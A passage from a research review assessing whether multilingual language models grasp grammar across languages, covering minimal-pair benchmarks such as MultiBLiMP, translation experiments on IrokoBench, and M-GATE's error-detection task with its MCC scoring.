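Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, used questions that depend much more directly on grammar. One question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, given the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." The answer is yes, but the names and the verb alone are not enough to work it out, because changing "was deceived by" to "deceived" would reverse the roles of Lucy and Mary. The other items also join two short clauses made of common words, so rare vocabulary is unlikely to cause the errors.

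Native-speaking linguists adapted 40 such items from English into 11 other languages. Forty people per language answered them, and the researchers ran each model 40 times. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers in seven of the languages; guessing would score 50%.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
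| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored clearly higher in Spanish and Italian than in English, while Grok-3 scored about the same in all three. GPT-4o also scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, even though Catalan has far less online text. Catalan's similarity to Spanish may help, since all three models did better in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish.

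Japanese has far more online text than Catalan, but DeepSeek-V3 did no better than guessing in Japanese. People scored at least 94% in every language, so the Japanese sentences were not confusing. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the script and the way models split text into tokens may be responsible. Languages also form the passive in different ways, and the study did not test whether some of these are harder for models.

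These results show that models can fail a grammatical task in a language with plenty of text and succeed in one with much less. We can't infer from them how models would do in a language like Fon, because all 12 languages tested have more text. The models are also older than those in da Silva and Eicher's study, and the instructions limited them to one-word answers, which left no room to work through the sentence in writing.

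### Do knowledge and reasoning tests measure language?

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that many multilingual tests mostly measure a model's knowledge and reasoning rather than its command of a language. For example, models that scored well on INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge with questions written in each language, also tended to score well on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test in English (rank correlation 0.83). For competition mathematics, the correlation between scores on a translated test and an English one was 0.94.

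They also classified the errors a large Qwen model made in 11 languages. Most errors on INCLUDE were factual, and in Bengali and Chinese over 96% came from missing knowledge rather than from misreading the question. Most errors on the mathematics test were in logic or calculation, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai.

The objection is convincing as a warning about ranking models. If one model beats another on INCLUDE, it is most likely because it knows more facts or reasons better. But the correlations are based on only six systems (three models, each with and without extended reasoning). They also compare models with each other, so they cannot explain why a single model scores lower in Wolof than in English.

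IrokoBench uses the same knowledge questions in every language, which makes it possible to check whether missing knowledge explains the gap. GPT-4o answered 87.4% of them correctly in English but 37.8% in Wolof. Missing knowledge cannot explain that difference, since the model could produce most of the facts in English. Either it failed to interpret the Wolof questions, or it failed to retrieve those facts when asked in Wolof. INCLUDE does not allow this comparison, because its questions differ between languages.

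The error classification has a similar weakness. If a model can answer a question correctly in English but gets it wrong in Bengali, the error looks factual even though the language caused it. A researcher would have to ask the same question in English to detect this.

Skorobogat and colleagues answer that the errors occur in English, because models mostly write out their reasoning in English whatever the language of the question. That is largely true of the mathematics test. But on INCLUDE, according to their appendix, the Qwen model whose errors they sorted always reasoned in the language of the question.

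The error analysis also covers few languages with very little text. It includes Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, but none of the languages it names is as poorly resourced as Fon or Wolof. When a model understands nearly every question, its remaining errors are bound to be about facts or logic, but misreading should account for many more errors in languages where it understands few of the questions. In the same paper's round-trip translation test, most models did far worse on translation chains that included languages such as Hausa and Quechua, which is a reason to doubt that they would understand questions in those languages as reliably as questions in French.

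So the objection holds best for well-resourced languages. For less-resourced languages, a knowledge test can reveal a language problem if its questions are the same as the English ones, but it cannot show whether the problem is with words or grammar.

### Translating the question first

Another way to separate reading from reasoning is to translate the question into English before giving it to the model. If the score rises, the model had the knowledge or skill but had trouble with the original language. Adelani and colleagues did this for all of IrokoBench with NLLB-200, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. The table gives average scores over the three tasks.

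| Model | English originals | African languages | African languages translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 73.5 | 34.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.3 | 37.1 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 58.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 59.0 | 49.6 |

Translation raised the scores of the two open models, LLaMA and Gemma, and lowered those of the two closed models, Gemini and GPT-4o, leaving all four about equal. Translation quality probably limited all four scores, since the translator handled these languages better than the open models did but worse than the closed ones.

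Translation into English helped most in arithmetic. In Amharic, LLaMA solved 17.6% of the word problems directly and 54.8% after translation, compared with 86.8% of the English originals. More than half of its loss in Amharic therefore came from difficulty reading the problem. The rest may come from errors in the machine translation or in the original human translation into Amharic. In Wolof, which NLLB-200 translates poorly, translation raised LLaMA's knowledge score by only about one point.

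Translating only part of the prompt can work better than translating all or none of it. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) divided prompts into the instruction, the text to work on, the solved examples and the answer. They tried up to 24 combinations of English and the original language, in 35 languages and four tasks. For most languages, some mixture beat prompts entirely in either language. This comparison favours mixtures, because the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck. The models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are also old.

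When the answer had to be a phrase taken from the passage, scores in low-resource languages were higher with the passage left untranslated. In Assamese, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 0.10 with everything in English, 0.24 with everything in Assamese and 0.56 with the best mixture. The simple explanation, which should still apply, is that after the passage is translated into English and the answer back into Assamese, the answer may no longer match the original phrase, even if the model found the right place.

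Translation can also damage questions written in a well-resourced language. When NLLB-200 translated the French versions of IrokoBench into English, GPT-4o's score fell by seven points on knowledge and by more than eight on inference. Inference questions are especially easy to damage because a small change, such as "some" becoming "all", can alter whether one sentence follows from another.

A score after translation measures the translator and the model together, so it can hide a weakness in either. LLaMA solves 54.8% of the Amharic problems when they are translated first, which is evidence that it can do arithmetic, but it solves 17.6% when someone types them in Amharic without a translator.

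## Testing grammar by comparing sentence probabilities

Reading tests cannot separate grammar from vocabulary. Minimal pairs come closer, because the two sentences contain the same words and only one form differs.

### How the test works

Researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the two sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The product is tiny for any sentence of normal length, so researchers add logarithms instead:

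log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + ... + log P(last token | all earlier tokens)

The vertical bar means "given". The sum is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence. If the grammatical sentence has the higher sum, the pair counts as correct. Guessing gets 50% of the pairs right.

The example below compares "The nets by the boat are wet" with the ungrammatical "The nets by the boat is wet". The numbers are invented, with natural logarithms and one token per word.

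| Part of the sentence | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The nets by the boat | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| are / is | −2.3 (probability 10%) | −3.0 (probability 5%) |
| wet | −4.6 (probability 1%) | −4.8 (probability 0.8%) |
| Total | −27.9 | −28.8 |

The first five words add the same amount to both totals. The correct sentence's total is 0.9 higher, which makes it about 2.5 times as probable, so the model gets this pair right. A difference of 0.1 or 10 in the same direction would count the same. The pair is harder than it looks because the noun next to the verb is the singular "boat", so a model that relied on neighbouring words would favour "is".

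The method needs the model's probabilities, so the studies below all used models with public weights. Its results are also weak evidence of how well a model writes.

### How MultiBLiMP was built

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, published 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. Nobody could write that many by hand, so a program made them from two databases. Universal Dependencies contains real sentences in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of each word. UniMorph lists the forms of words, such as "walk" and "walks", with their grammatical features. The program works in four steps:

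1. It finds sentences with a noun as subject and a verb that could agree with it.
2. It checks whether the language really requires that agreement.
3. It replaces the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender.
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs of each type, choosing a varied mix of words and sentence structures.

Turkish shows why the second step matters. Turkish speakers can say either *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* or *oğlanlar yürüyor* for "the boys are walking", although the verb in the second is singular. If the program treated the singular verb as a mistake, it would penalise models for accepting correct Turkish. It therefore counts how often subjects and verbs agree in number in the database. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish, so the program leaves out the Turkish plural pairs.

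This check needs many sentences, and when the database has too few for a conclusive result, the program keeps the pairs anyway. In 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement passed the test for certainty. Jumelet and colleagues only spot-checked the results, so some pairs in languages with little data may not contain a real mistake.

MultiBLiMP tests only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, so it leaves out languages that lack such agreement, such as Chinese and Japanese. Indo-European languages are heavily over-represented. It also has no Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba, which makes its results hard to compare with those of the African-language tests of comprehension and arithmetic.

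The best of the 42 large models that Jumelet and colleagues tested averaged 90.2%. But in 14 languages the best score came from Goldfish, a set of small models that each learned a single language from at most one gigabyte of text. Goldfish models beat the much larger Llama 3 8B in 39 of the 70 languages they cover and lost to it in seven. So in many of these languages, a model can learn agreement from a modest amount of text. The large models may do worse because each language is only a small share of their training text, or because all the languages share one model.

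### Accuracy by amount of text

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six model families (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and TinyAya) on a slightly smaller version of MultiBLiMP, with 121,305 pairs. It sorted the languages into four tiers by their number of tokens in Common Crawl and weighted each language equally, however many pairs it has. The table shows the average for the largest model in each family.

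| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Each tier has roughly a hundredth of the text of the tier above, but the drop in score grows at each step. Base models lose 4 points between the first tier and the second, then 11, then 18. The tiers rank in the same order for all six families. In the lowest tier, the families' base models range from 68.6% for Gemma 4 to 62.1% for TinyAya, a small model whose developers set out to support low-resource languages.

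Errors in the lowest tier often involve large differences in probability. Chen and Jumelet compared the probabilities that Gemma 3 27B, as a base model, assigned to the two sentences in each pair. On a tenth of the lowest tier's pairs, it rated the ungrammatical sentence at least about 150 times as probable as the grammatical one. When it favored the grammatical sentence, the largest differences were nearly as large as in the best-resourced languages. A model that had learned nothing about a language and had no bias would produce mostly small differences in both directions. The large differences suggest that the model often follows a regular pattern that is right for some pairs and wrong for others.

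### Living languages and small test sets

Ten of the 36 languages in the lowest tier, including Gothic, Hittite and Ancient Egyptian, have no native speakers today, but they do not lower the tier's average. In the appendix's scores for Gemma 3 27B as a base model, the ten extinct languages average 70.6% and the 26 living ones 65.2%. One reason is that some extinct languages resemble a modern language with plenty of text, such as Middle French, on which the model scored 97.3%.

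Small test sets are a bigger problem. Tupinambá has nine pairs and Warlpiri has 12, but each counts as much towards the average as Church Slavonic, which has 4,166. When Chen and Jumelet kept only the 12 largest test sets in the tier, Gemma 3's average rose from 66.7% to 72.0%. That is still well below its 86.6% in the tier above, so the drop is real, though probably smaller than the average over all the test sets suggests.

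The average also hides enormous differences between living languages. These are some of Gemma 3 27B's scores on test sets with more than 100 pairs:

| Language | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 705 | 84.5% |
| Livvi | 190 | 83.2% |
| Ligurian | 254 | 82.3% |
| Komi-Zyrian | 320 | 70.6% |
| K'iche' | 131 | 65.6% |
| Nheengatu | 720 | 61.4% |
| Erzya | 464 | 51.7% |
| Karo | 120 | 46.7% |

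Livvi is close to Finnish and Ligurian to Italian, which probably helps. Karo's score has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is consistent with guessing.

Wolof's high score is harder to explain. Qwen 3's smallest base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 83.8% in Wolof, almost the same as Gemma 3 with 27 billion. In Icelandic the same two models scored 61.8% and 95.7%. Larger models normally do much better on agreement, so the models may be choosing correctly in many of the Wolof pairs for a reason simpler than grammar. One published pair contrasts the correct *na* with the incorrect *nañu*, and a model that favours shorter words would get it right. Jumelet and colleagues found a similar bias across languages. Models were more likely to choose wrongly when the correct form split into more tokens than the incorrect one.

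The same bias can push a score below 50%. Gemma 3 got 11% of the Tupinambá pairs and 17% of the Warlpiri pairs right. A model that doesn't know a language therefore won't necessarily score 50% on it, and a score on a single language means little unless larger models, or models with more training in that language, do better.

### The cost of post-training

Post-trained models scored lower than base models in every tier, by 3.5 points on average over all 101 languages. Jumelet and colleagues found a similar drop of 3.3 points across their 42 models. After post-training, Gemma 4 assigned a higher probability to "Many details remains to be worked out" than to the version with "remain", although the base model had ranked the two sentences correctly.

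Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages pay the highest price. In plain percentage points they do not: the lowest tier lost 2.8 points, less than any other. The conclusion depends on dividing each loss by the part of the base score that lies above chance:

normalised loss = (base score − post-trained score) / (base score − 50)

In Hebrew, for example, Gemma 3 27B's score fell 7.9 points from 92.2%, a loss of 19% of its margin above chance. In English, it fell 3.0 points from 99.2%, a loss of 6%. Applying the formula to the tier averages in the table above gives losses of 7%, 9%, 13% and 18%, from the best-resourced tier to the least-resourced.

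Dividing is reasonable because a model that scores 65% can lose only 15 points before reaching chance. But it magnifies noise, because a small error in the base score changes the result a lot. For Gemma 3 27B, the normalised loss was 20.6% in the lowest tier and 16.1% in the next, and the margins of error overlap.

Comparing individual pairs seems to give stronger support. Chen and Jumelet took pairs that the base model got right by the same margin and checked which ones the post-trained model got wrong. In every family, the odds of such an error were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the highest. However, this analysis counts pairs rather than languages, and based on the appendix's figures, 63% of the lowest tier's pairs come from the ten extinct languages. The result is therefore good evidence about extinct languages such as Church Slavonic, but weaker evidence about living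 ones such as Wolof.

The differences between model families are larger than those between tiers. The average normalised loss was 1.4% for TinyAya and 30.9% for Gemma 4. Developers do not publish enough about their post-training to explain this difference.

Part of the loss may come from how Chen and Jumelet ran the test. They gave base models the bare sentence but gave post-trained models the sentence inside the usual chat format. Jumelet and colleagues tried several chat formats with Gemma 3 and none raised its scores, which makes this explanation less likely, at least for that model.

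### Naming the language first

Chen and Jumelet also tested the effect of putting a short cue before each sentence, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"). With a cue in the language being tested, the post-trained models' average rose from 78.3% to 80.6%. The gain was close to zero in the best-resourced languages. In the lowest tier, it averaged 2.1 points across all the post-trained models, or 2.8 points in the 23 languages that had a full translation of the cue.

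Chen and Jumelet argue that cues in the tested language reveal grammatical knowledge that sentence probabilities alone don't show. But a cue in English raised the average to 80.1%, so most of the benefit came without any text in the tested language. Perhaps the cue helps by identifying the language, which is hard to do from the first few words of a sentence in Livvi. Either way, cues add only two or three points, while the gap between the highest and lowest tiers is more than 30.

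### Asking the model instead

The researchers also showed each model both sentences, asked which one was grammatical, and told it to reply only with 1 or 2. The table compares the two methods' results for post-trained models, averaged over all the languages.

| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5% | 74.0% |
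| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6% | 54.8% |

The models score within eight points of each other when judged by the probabilities they assign to sentences, but two of them do barely better than guessing when judged by their answers to questions. Llama 3 clearly has some grasp of agreement, but it can't use it to answer a question about two numbered sentences. In the best-resourced languages, the difference between the two methods shrank with model size, from 23 points for the smallest Gemma 3 to 4 points for the largest. Chen and Jumelet turned off the reasoning mode of the models that have one, so all the models had to answer immediately.

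For the two models that did worst when asked, the difference was smaller in the lowest tier than in the highest, falling from 23 points to 12 for Llama 3 and from 28 to 13 for TinyAya. For the other four, it changed by less than four points. When a model's probabilities barely beat chance, its answers have little room to be worse, so the smaller differences don't mean that Llama 3 and TinyAya explain themselves better in Erzya than in English.

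Gemma 4 may have lost less knowledge of grammar in post-training than the drop in its probability-based score suggests. That score fell by 9.5 points, but the score fell by only 2 points when the researchers asked the model directly. Post-training changes the kind of text a model is likely to produce, so it could alter the probabilities of ordinary sentences without erasing much knowledge of grammar. Neither method measures that knowledge alone, and the question used here is easier than error-detection tasks such as the one in M-GATE, which show the model only one sentence.

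### Basque, Hindi and Swahili

Subject-verb agreement is a small part of grammar. In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) chose a characteristic rule in each of three languages and generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each structure. They had ten native speakers of each language judge a sample, and dropped two sets of Swahili pairs for which the speakers did not reliably pick the intended sentence.

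In Basque, the auxiliary verb agrees with the objects as well as the subject. "The salesman prepared the tomatoes" needs the auxiliary *zituen* because "tomatoes" is plural, while a singular object would take *zuen*. The 18 models tested averaged 74% accuracy. Most of the errors came from sentences with an indirect object, such as "gave the tomatoes to the child". These need a separate set of auxiliaries, which a model cannot infer from simpler sentences, and indirect objects are only about an eighth as common as subjects in a collection of annotated Basque text.

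In Hindi, the form of the verb depends on whether the subject carries the marker *ne*. The models averaged 87%, and all did well except multilingual BERT, an early model covering about 100 languages. It favoured the verb form for habitual actions even after *ne*, where that form is wrong. This error is hard to explain by rarity, because the correct form is slightly more common than the habitual one in a sample of Hindi text.

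Swahili nouns belong to classes, and verbs and adjectives take a prefix that matches the noun's class. In "The houses of these old scientists are red", the word for "red" must be *nyekundu*, to match "houses", not *wekundu*, which would match the nearer noun, "scientists". The models averaged 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Three of them scored above 70% on the simplest sentences, which had only a short phrase between the subject and the verb, but scores fell sharply with longer phrases such as "of these old scientists".

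Each language was tested on a different rule, so these averages do not show that Swahili is harder for models than Hindi. The models are also old and weak by current standards. Comparisons within a language are more useful. The same model could handle Basque agreement in a simple sentence but fail when the sentence had an indirect object, so Basque agreement involves more than one skill.

### Case endings in Georgian

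*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) tests language models on the noun endings that mark who does what. In "The child draws a picture", the Georgian word for "child" is *bavshvi*, in the nominative case. In "The child drew a picture", it is *bavshvma*, in the ergative, and in a third set of tenses it is *bavshvs*, in the dative. Each of the 370 tests offers all three forms, so guessing scores 33%.

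Gallagher and Heyer scored the tests in two ways. They compared the summed probabilities of whole sentences, as in MultiBLiMP, and the probabilities of the changed word alone. Comparing one word is more direct, but it doesn't suit models that process text from left to right, because in Georgian the verb that determines a noun's ending often comes after the noun. They therefore used this method only for the five models that can use the words on both sides. These models chose correctly in 88.6% of the tests that required the nominative, 48.8% of those that required the dative, and 24.4% of those that required the ergative.

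The high nominative score partly reflects the models' tendency to choose the nominative even when it is wrong. When they failed an ergative test, they chose the nominative about three times out of four. A model that always chose the nominative would score 100% on tests where it is correct. Multilingual BERT came close to always choosing it, scoring 100% on one set of nominative tests and 8% on the ergative.

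Gallagher and Heyer link the ranking to how common the cases are. This is convincing for the ergative, which occurs 475 times in their annotated Georgian corpus, compared with 11,438 times for the nominative. But frequency does not explain why the dative, which occurs 10,034 times, scored far lower than the nominative.

The largest model in the study, with 1.3 billion parameters and extra training on Georgian, was the only one that did well throughout. It chose the ergative correctly 84% of the time when scored on whole sentences, so the rule is learnable. But a good agreement score would not have predicted the other models' failures. Even the smallest Gemma 3 base model, with one billion parameters, scored 95.1% on MultiBLiMP's 204 Georgian agreement pairs.

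### Words that need a negative

*Ever* is a polarity item, a word that normally needs a negative or a similar setting, such as a question. "Nobody ever swims here" is fine, but "Somebody ever swims here" is not. To get this right, a model has to connect two words that may be far apart, and the rule depends on meaning as well as structure. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,866 such pairs in 33 living languages, most of them well-resourced.

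Twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0%. They scored 98.5% in English and did worst in Icelandic (77.7%), the Nynorsk form of Norwegian (83.1%) and Slovak (84.3%). Icelandic scores ranged from 53.2% for Aya to 93.6% for Gemma 3 27B. Some of the test sets are very small, with 47 pairs in Icelandic and six in Indonesian.

Güven and colleagues compared six models' scores on polarity items with their MultiBLiMP scores on agreement, using the 28 languages that both benchmarks cover. The models averaged 89.7% on polarity items and 94.4% on agreement. The strongest model, Gemma 3 27B, did equally well on both, while OLMo 2, whose agreement scores were already low, scored 11 points lower on polarity items. They suggest that models need more text in a language to learn polarity items, because these are much rarer than verbs with subjects. If they are right, a model that is just starting to get agreement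 right in a low-resource language may still do badly on rarer constructions. The benchmark can't confirm this because it includes no language as poorly resourced as Wolof or Erzya.

Many of the pairs can be solved by counting short word sequences. A program that used only sequences of up to five words, with no neural network, scored 63.2%. The multilingual models scored 94.5% on the pairs this program got right and 87.7% on the others. A high score on natural sentences can therefore come partly from familiar phrases, so the pairs the program got wrong are a better test of syntax.

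### A review of 337 articles

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models, published up to July 2025. Eleven of these articles gave separate results for each kind of rule in the main English set of minimal pairs. In those 11, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for polarity items and for rules about which objects a verb can take.

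For other languages, Graichen and colleagues combined 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies covering 113 languages. They grouped the languages by Joshi and colleagues' resource classes and allowed for differences between models, studies and kinds of grammar. Each step up in class was associated with a gain of about 7 points. Across these languages, models scored above average on agreement and below average on negation, polarity items and sentence structure.

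Seven points per class adds up to roughly 30 points between the highest and lowest classes, close to the gap Chen and Jumelet found. The two results are not independent, because 77% of the review's agreement scores come from MultiBLiMP. The estimate also assumes that each step between classes makes the same difference, whereas Chen and Jumelet's tiers show small losses near the top and large ones near the bottom. More than half of the review's results come from BERT and its variants, which are older and much smaller than today's chatbots.

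## Asking models to find errors and tag words

Asking a model direct questions is closer to everyday use than testing it on minimal pairs. Chatbot users can't see sentence probabilities, so someone who wants to know whether a letter in Tigrinya contains mistakes has to ask, and the model has to answer in words or choose from a list. Companies face the same problem when they use models to check translations or write to customers. However, a wrong answer is weaker evidence than a minimal-pair failure that the model lacks the grammar.

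### When answers and probabilities disagree

Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, used both methods to test 19 models on the same 1,444 minimal pairs. They first compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences in each pair. Then they labelled the sentences A and B and asked the model in Ukrainian which one followed the standard language. The table gives average accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

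| What the pair tests | Comparing probabilities | Asking directly |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 95.1% | 83.8% |
| Adjective agreement | 86.9% | 78.5% |
| Noun form after a number | 84.5% | 75.6% |
| Expressions copied from Russian | 77.3% | 68.1% |
| Case required by the verb | 76.8% | 64.8% |
| Form used to address someone | 15.3% | 32.5% |

Asking the models lowered scores by 8 to 12 points in every row but the last. One cause was the position of the answers. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the sentences, and ten of the 19 models chose the same letter both times in more than 95% of pairs. One of these ten has 12 billion parameters, while a post-trained model with 4 billion chose the same sentence in both orders about two-thirds of the time. Post-training therefore mattered more than size. The scores in the table average each model's preference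 over both orders, which cancels a constant bias towards one letter, but asking only once leaves that bias in.

The last row has a different explanation. Standard Ukrainian uses the vocative form *Olezhe* to address a man named Oleh, but the models gave a higher probability to the sentence with plain *Oleh* in about six out of seven pairs. Vocative forms split into slightly more tokens, which lowers their probability, but correcting for length raised the score only to 32.3%. A model with extra training on Ukrainian reached 95.0% with the same correction, so models can learn the form. The models usually get the vocative wrong however the researchers test them, whereas most of their trouble with subject-verb agreement lies in answering the question. Ukrainian has far more online text than Fijian or Wolof, so neither problem is limited to low-resource languages.

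Even when a model answers correctly, it may not be using the same knowledge that it uses to write. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' answers to questions such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" with the probabilities the models assign to text, and concludes that the models fail to introspect. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports that small models find explicit judgements difficult, and suggests that larger ones may overcome this by drawing on knowledge separate from what they use to produce text. If so, a model could get better at finding errors without getting better at writing.

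Asking a model sometimes works better than comparing probabilities. Burkert and colleagues point to an early experiment in Mandarin by Hu and Levy, in which asking gave an accuracy of about 80% and comparing probabilities gave about 60%.

### How M-GATE tests error detection

Burkert and colleagues built M-GATE's grammar task to be difficult. For each of 30 languages, three professional linguists wrote sentences that test grammar English lacks, about half of them with a mistake. (The English set tests difficult points of English instead.) The linguists tried each sentence on five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1) and kept only those that at least two models misclassified. Review by the other two linguists then removed about one in six of these sentences. From the rest, Burkert and colleagues chose 50 sentences with a mistake and 50 without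 for each language, favouring those that the most models had misclassified.

The scored sentences are kept secret so that they stay out of training data, but examples of the same kind have been published. One is the Fijian sentence from the start of this report with the wrong verb form, *Keitou sa kana na ika ka siwa e na mataka*.

| Language | Meaning | Mistake | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
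| Fijian | We ate the fish that was caught in the morning. | *kana* instead of *kania* | 3 of 5 |
| Finnish | We were supposed to go to Thailand. | *Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan* | 3 of 5 |
| Czech | We must avoid these unnecessary mistakes in the future. | Dative case instead of genitive | 3 of 5 |
| Khmer | I bought two sets of clothes. | Wrong counting word for clothing | 4 of 5 |

The model sees one sentence at a time, with no correct version for comparison, and must answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the sentence has any grammar or spelling issues. Many of the mistakes are common among native speakers, so models may have learned to accept them.

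Burkert and colleagues work for TrainAI, part of the language-services company RWS, which stands to gain if customers believe that models still need human linguists. The test sentences are secret, so outsiders can't rerun the test to check the scores.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

M-GATE's main score for this task is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes of a yes/no judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models, flagged an average of 78% of the sentences with mistakes and passed 58% of the correct ones. The table applies these rates to 100 sentences.

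| | Model answers "Yes, there is an error" | Model answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence has an error | 39 true positives (TP) | 11 false negatives (FN) |
| Sentence is correct | 21 false positives (FP) | 29 true negatives (TN) |

The formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

With these numbers:

MCC = (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) = 900 / 2,449 ≈ 0.37

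The model's accuracy is 68%, only 18 points higher than it would get by answering "No" to everything. That strategy makes the denominator of the MCC zero, in which case Burkert and colleagues set the MCC to 0 by convention. A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and one that gets every sentence wrong has an MCC of −1.

### Results on hard and ordinary sentences

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, at 0.36. Even with each model at its best setting, the median of the 53 models was −0.02, and 29 scored at or below chance. On average, the models caught 44% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 46% of the correct sentences. They leaned slightly towards accepting text, flagging 45% of all sentences when half contained a mistake, but the larger problem is that they barely distinguished correct sentences from incorrect ones.

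Much of this comes from how Burkert and colleagues chose the sentences. They selected ones that a panel of models had gotten wrong, so those models would do badly on them whatever their overall ability. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which were on the panel, are among the lowest scorers. Qwen 3-235B scored lowest, at −0.34. It was not on the panel, but it probably makes many of the same errors.

To check how much the selection mattered, Burkert and colleagues tested five models or settings on 541 other sentences by the same linguists.

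| Model | MCC on ordinary errors | MCC on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

The best models can clearly detect many grammatical errors, but their scores on ordinary errors probably overstate how well they do this. Burkert and colleagues describe the sentences with ordinary errors as free of adversarial selection, yet they kept only those that had fooled at most one of the five panel models, which biases the set towards easy sentences. The set also has only about 18 sentences per language, and the published averages do not show whether the models did as well in Fijian as in French.

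Letting a model reason before it answered usually helped. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 with the most reasoning. A few models did worse with reasoning, including Grok 4.20, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 49%. The same reasoning setting improved Grok's score in M-GATE's translation task, so it had not harmed the model's ability with languages in general.

A chatbot asked to check a difficult sentence may also give a different answer if asked again. When Burkert and colleagues ran the models three times at their normal settings, the best and worst runs in a given language typically differed by 22 percentage points of accuracy.

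### Why M-GATE can't rank languages by grammar

Most models did better than chance on the Kinyarwanda sentences, but nearly all scored at or below chance on the Japanese and Polish ones. Japanese makes up 5.7% of the pages in Common Crawl, Polish 2.0%, and Kinyarwanda 0.003%. If the scores were comparable across languages, they would suggest, surprisingly, that models learn grammar better from less text.

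Scores for different languages aren't comparable, because each language has its own sentences about its own rules, and nobody has matched their difficulty. The Polish linguists may have found harder sentences. Selecting the hardest sentences can widen the difference, because a language with many candidates that four or five models misjudged ends up with a harder set than one where only two models misjudged most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51 on sentences that two panel models had misjudged and −0.03 on those that four or five had misjudged, although the balance of correct and incorrect sentences also differed between these groups.

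Sentence length may also complicate the results, because length alone would predict the right answer for 72% to 90% of the sentences in Kinyarwanda, Fijian, Quechua and Assamese. Burkert and colleagues found no sign that models used this, since the models did no better where length predicted the right answer.

The scores are useful for comparing models within one language, or for tracking performance in that language as new models appear. In Nepali, for example, newer models tend to do better. But with 100 sentences per language, a single score has a margin of error of about 0.2. The task also doesn't require a model to identify the mistake, so a model that answers "Yes" to the Fijian sentence gets full credit even if it misidentifies *mataka* as the error.

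M-GATE's grammar task therefore provides little evidence for or against the claim that syntax explains the gap. It shows that models can miss subtle mistakes in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but not whether they do worse in low-resource ones.

### Tagging historical languages

Linguists use text tagged with parts of speech, such as noun or verb, to search for particular constructions, but tagging by hand is slow. In *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages*, Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero (2026) tested whether large language models could tag texts in Ancient Greek, Classical Armenian, Old Georgian and Syriac from the 4th to the 15th centuries.

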